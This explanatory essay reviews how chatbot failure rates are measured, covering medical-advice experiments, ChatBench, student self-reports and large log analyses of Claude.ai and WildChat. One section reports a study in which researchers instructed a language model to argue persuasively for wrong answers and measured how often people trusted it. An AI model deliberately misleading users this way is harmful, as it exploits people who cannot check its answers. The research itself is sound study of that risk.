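People who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario chose the wrong kind of care more than half of the time, and students who described their own ChatGPT conversations reported failures in 23% of them. Neither figure is a general failure rate for everyday use. Researchers running an experiment can check the result but also choose the task, while records of people using chatbots for their own tasks rarely show the outcome.

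### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

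The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. For comparison, the researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with simulated patients.

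| Who answered | Right course of action | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 64.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| Command R+ alone | 55.5% | 90.8% |
| People using one of these models | at most 44.2% | at most 34.5% |
| Simulated patients using one of these models | 57.3% | 60.7% |

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that the control group succeeded up to about 48% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

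The last column probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so longer lists were more likely to be correct, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice between five courses of action doesn't have this problem. On that choice, the models working alone averaged 56.3%, at least 12 points more than the people who used them, although the difference for Llama 3 could be due to chance.

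### Where the information got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Participants then named one in at most 34.5% of their answers. The success rate fell by roughly 26 points before the model made its suggestions and by at least 34 points afterwards.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

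Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. But more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. To do better, a newer model would have to ask the patient for more information, as a doctor does, and make its main recommendation harder to miss.

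### What simulated patients missed

GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge in 300 simulated conversations. It chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with an average of 43.0% across all four groups of people. Its results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient was right either in all ten runs or in none.

The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When a scenario's success rate was ten points higher in simulation, the success rate with people was only two to three points higher for the course of action, and no higher for the relevant conditions. The small increase for the course of action partly reflects the simulation's extreme scores. If simulated success rates are nearly all 0% or 100% and human rates lie closer together, a large difference in simulation will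 correspond to a small one with people, even if the scenarios rank in the same order in both. A rank correlation would be a fairer test. The estimates are also very uncertain because each model had only ten scenarios.

Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people would do when using the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

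### Exam questions in conversation

ChatBench, by Chang and colleagues, also compared models alone with people using them. It covers 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The gap shrank to nine points when people used the chatbot right away, and to five when they first tried the question by themselves. A company choosing between these models based on their scores alone would have greatly overestimated how much more the better one would help its users.

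People narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and Llama in two ways. They often left out part of the question, so GPT-4o got some answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. Only 34% of conversations went the way an exam benchmark assumes, with the person passing on the question almost word for word, the model answering, and the person submitting that answer.

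Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong, although the model alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of the failures therefore began before the person had a correct answer to accept or reject. In the medical experiment, more failures occurred after the model had made its suggestions, perhaps because participants had to choose among several plausible conditions.

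The chatbot still helped more than it harmed. When people answered a question first alone and then with the chatbot, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. At these rates, a group that got half of the questions right alone would get 72% right with the chatbot. This looks so much better than the medical result partly because people in ChatBench first answered without any help, while the control group in the medical experiment could search the web.

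The user's expertise may also affect how often conversations fail. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to tell the model about and which of its suggestions fit.

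Chang and colleagues also used their data to test a simulated user. Its accuracy on each question in conversations with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.41 with that of real people. GPT-4o's accuracy when working alone predicted human accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49. The simulated user overestimated people's success because it did not reproduce their mistakes. Training it on part of the human conversations raised its correlation on new questions to 0.63.

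### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

Both kinds of experiment have an answer key, but people using a chatbot at home usually don't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, the model always argued for the right answer at first, and for others, it always argued for the wrong one.

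When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one, which was always wrong, 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive, so participants without feedback did not learn to distrust the unreliable assistant.

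These were difficult conditions for the participants. In a preliminary test, people had answered the questions correctly 47% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing, so they had little knowledge to check the assistant against. An assistant that deliberately argues for wrong answers may also be more convincing than one that makes an honest mistake. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and someone who asks about a tax rule may not find out for months whether the advice was right.

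Experts can have the same problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance (2026)* reports an experiment in which 46 physicians each made 16 decisions about skin conditions. Some of the model's answers and citations were wrong, which the invitation did not mention. The model made the physicians more accurate, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

### What students reported

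Ojewale and colleagues studied conversations in which students used ChatGPT for their own tasks, and identified failures from the students' notes and ratings. Over two weeks, 25 students submitted 194 usable conversations, of which 45 (23%) had failed. The average rating was still 4.19 out of five, so a company that looked only at average satisfaction could easily have missed the failures.

In 15 of the 45 failures, the model answered a different question from the one the student meant. Students reported factual errors in seven. The researchers treat seven as a lower bound, because students could report only the errors they noticed.

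The 23.1% applies to conversations that students thought were worth reflecting on, because the researchers had asked for those. Students may have left out routine successes, which would make the rate too high, or conversations they had quickly abandoned, which would make it too low.

Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for those with a single message. This difference is about three standard errors if every conversation is treated as independent, but it is less certain than that implies because all the conversations came from the same 25 students. Failed conversations contained an average of 6.11 messages from the student, compared with 3.12 in successful ones.

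### Why this does not show that length causes failure

People often write again because the first reply failed. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot one question. The first reply satisfies 70 of them, and they stop. Of the other 30, five give up and 25 write again. Of those 25, 15 get what they need and ten give up.

| Conversations | Number | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 75 | 5 | 7% |
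| With a follow-up | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 15 | 15% |

Conversations with a follow-up failed six times as often as the others, so a follow-up was a sign of trouble. But follow-ups halved the overall failure rate. If nobody had been able to write again, 30 people would have left without what they needed instead of 15. Ojewale and colleagues also interpret long conversations as a sign of difficulty, and their data support this better than the idea that length causes failure.

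The failure rate also varies with the kind of task. In the students' reports, the same share of writing and planning conversations had a follow-up (69.2%), but 26.9% of the writing conversations failed, compared with 11.5% of the planning ones. In a much larger collection of conversations with Claude, those with more at stake were longer, averaging 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks and 6.5 for trivial private ones.

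Skilled users may have longer conversations and more recorded failures partly because they attempt harder tasks and are more likely to object when something goes wrong. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found both differences by using language models to label conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. The most skilled users' tasks had an average difficulty of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. The most skilled users had a failure in 64% of their conversations, and the least skilled in 24%.

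This comparison is partly circular, because repeatedly refining the model's answers counted as one sign of skill, so conversations in which something needed fixing were more likely to be labeled "skilled". Still, the comparison is a good reason not to compare the failure rates of long and short conversations as if the same people had brought the same tasks to both.

The length of a conversation can also cause it to fail. The best evidence comes from the experiments described earlier, which kept the task the same but gave systems the request either all at once or in pieces. To test this with real users, researchers could randomly assign some of them to receive a form that collects all the details first, and compare how many people in each group reach their goal.

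### Friction in 249,834 conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from April and May 2026. They found friction in 49.7% of them, but a conversation with friction did not necessarily fail.

The researchers define friction as anything that impedes or slows the user's progress toward a goal. To detect it, they had a language model read each conversation and answer one question about any moment of "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment". The question listed misunderstandings, wrong outputs, unmet expectations, rounds of clarification and failed attempts as examples. A conversation can contain friction and still end in success, as when someone asks for a logo, dislikes the first version, explains why and gets a good one.

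For each conversation with friction, the model also judged whether the friction was productive, unproductive or mixed. Friction was productive if the user and Claude worked through the problem and made progress. *Anthropic's enabling independent research*, which announced the programme that supplied the data, describes friction as often productive.

In about half of the conversations with friction, the user tried to fix the problem directly, for example by correcting Claude or supplying missing material, and 61.8% of these conversations ended productively. A rough calculation from the published figures puts these productive repairs at about 15% of all conversations. Friction was therefore unproductive or mixed in at most 34% of all conversations. The true share is lower because other responses also worked, such as asking clarifying questions, which led to a productive outcome 67.1% of the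 time.

Shao and colleagues attribute 38.6% of cases of friction to the model, 19.4% to the user and 42.0% to both, typically when a vague request led to a misunderstanding. A system that asks a useful question about a vague request might produce more friction than one that guesses.

The accuracy of the labels is also unclear. The researchers tested each labelling instruction on ten conversations from WildChat. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until every label matched. The final match isn't an independent test, because they had used the same conversations to make the revisions. Even ten correct labels on new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

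The study leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and counts a session as successful if the person accomplished what they set out to do. This measure shows failure much more directly than friction does. But the record ends with the session, so it can't include bugs that appear later.

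### Failures that users don't mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked 63% as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, so counting complaints would have missed most of them.

Some of these failures are serious. In one common pattern, the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. In another, the reply looks plausible but addresses a different goal from the user's. A company that monitored only complaints and corrections would miss both.

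But the 63% probably includes many conversations that the users would call successful. The most common pattern was an abrupt end without explanation, but conversations also end that way when someone gets an answer and closes the window. In 63% of the sample, the user had written only one message. The models also looked for warning signs such as answering without asking for clarification and providing more than the user wanted, neither of which necessarily stops anyone from reaching a goal.

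The check on the labels was limited too. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels, but both had read the same short summary of warning signs instead of the conversation. When they read the full conversations, they agreed on 86%. Neither figure measures whether the users would have agreed with the models.

To see how much newer models had improved, Potts and Sudhof had four models from 2025 and 2026 give new answers to 2,000 single messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The new rate may understate the failures, because one of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, also did the grading, and a model is unlikely to detect a mistake it would make itself. The test also left out conversations with several turns.

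Even a very large log may not represent ordinary users. Of the 26,958 conversations that Potts and Sudhof labelled for their study of skill, 4,335 came from a single viral prompt for writing image descriptions, and another 1,654 apparently came from someone running a chatbot in a game's group chat. The researchers removed these conversations, 22% of the sample, from most of the analysis because including them would have changed the results considerably.

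### What each kind of evidence misses

The table shows how three methods would usually treat the same four situations.

| What happens | Experiment with an answer key | User's own report | Search for friction in a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user believes a wrong answer | Failure | Success | No friction, unless the labelling model spots the error |
| The user corrects an error and gets the right result | Success | Usually success | Friction |
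| The system is right, but the user decides otherwise | Failure | Usually success | Friction only if they argue about it |
| The result turns out to be useless a week later | Outside the experiment | Success, unless the user reports later | Outside the record |

The methods can therefore give very different failure rates for the same system even when every count is correct. Experiments do best on the first and third rows, but their participants, like the people who played customers in τ-bench, have little at stake. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than a participant who is reading about it, or might be too frightened to do so.

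A study could combine the methods by drawing conversations at random, asking the users whether they reached their goal, and having experts check some of the reported successes. Suppose 20 of 100 users report a failure. Experts then check a random 40 of the other 80 conversations and find a serious error in six. This suggests that about 12 of the 80 reported successes were failures, and that the overall failure rate is about 32% instead of 20%. Asking the same users again a week later would catch some of the problems in the last row.

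Ojewale and colleagues propose adding random sampling to their tool, which would be a good start. The expert check is harder to arrange because someone has to read private conversations. To protect users' privacy, Shao and colleagues received only totals for groups of conversations, so they could not check any label against the Claude.ai conversation it described.
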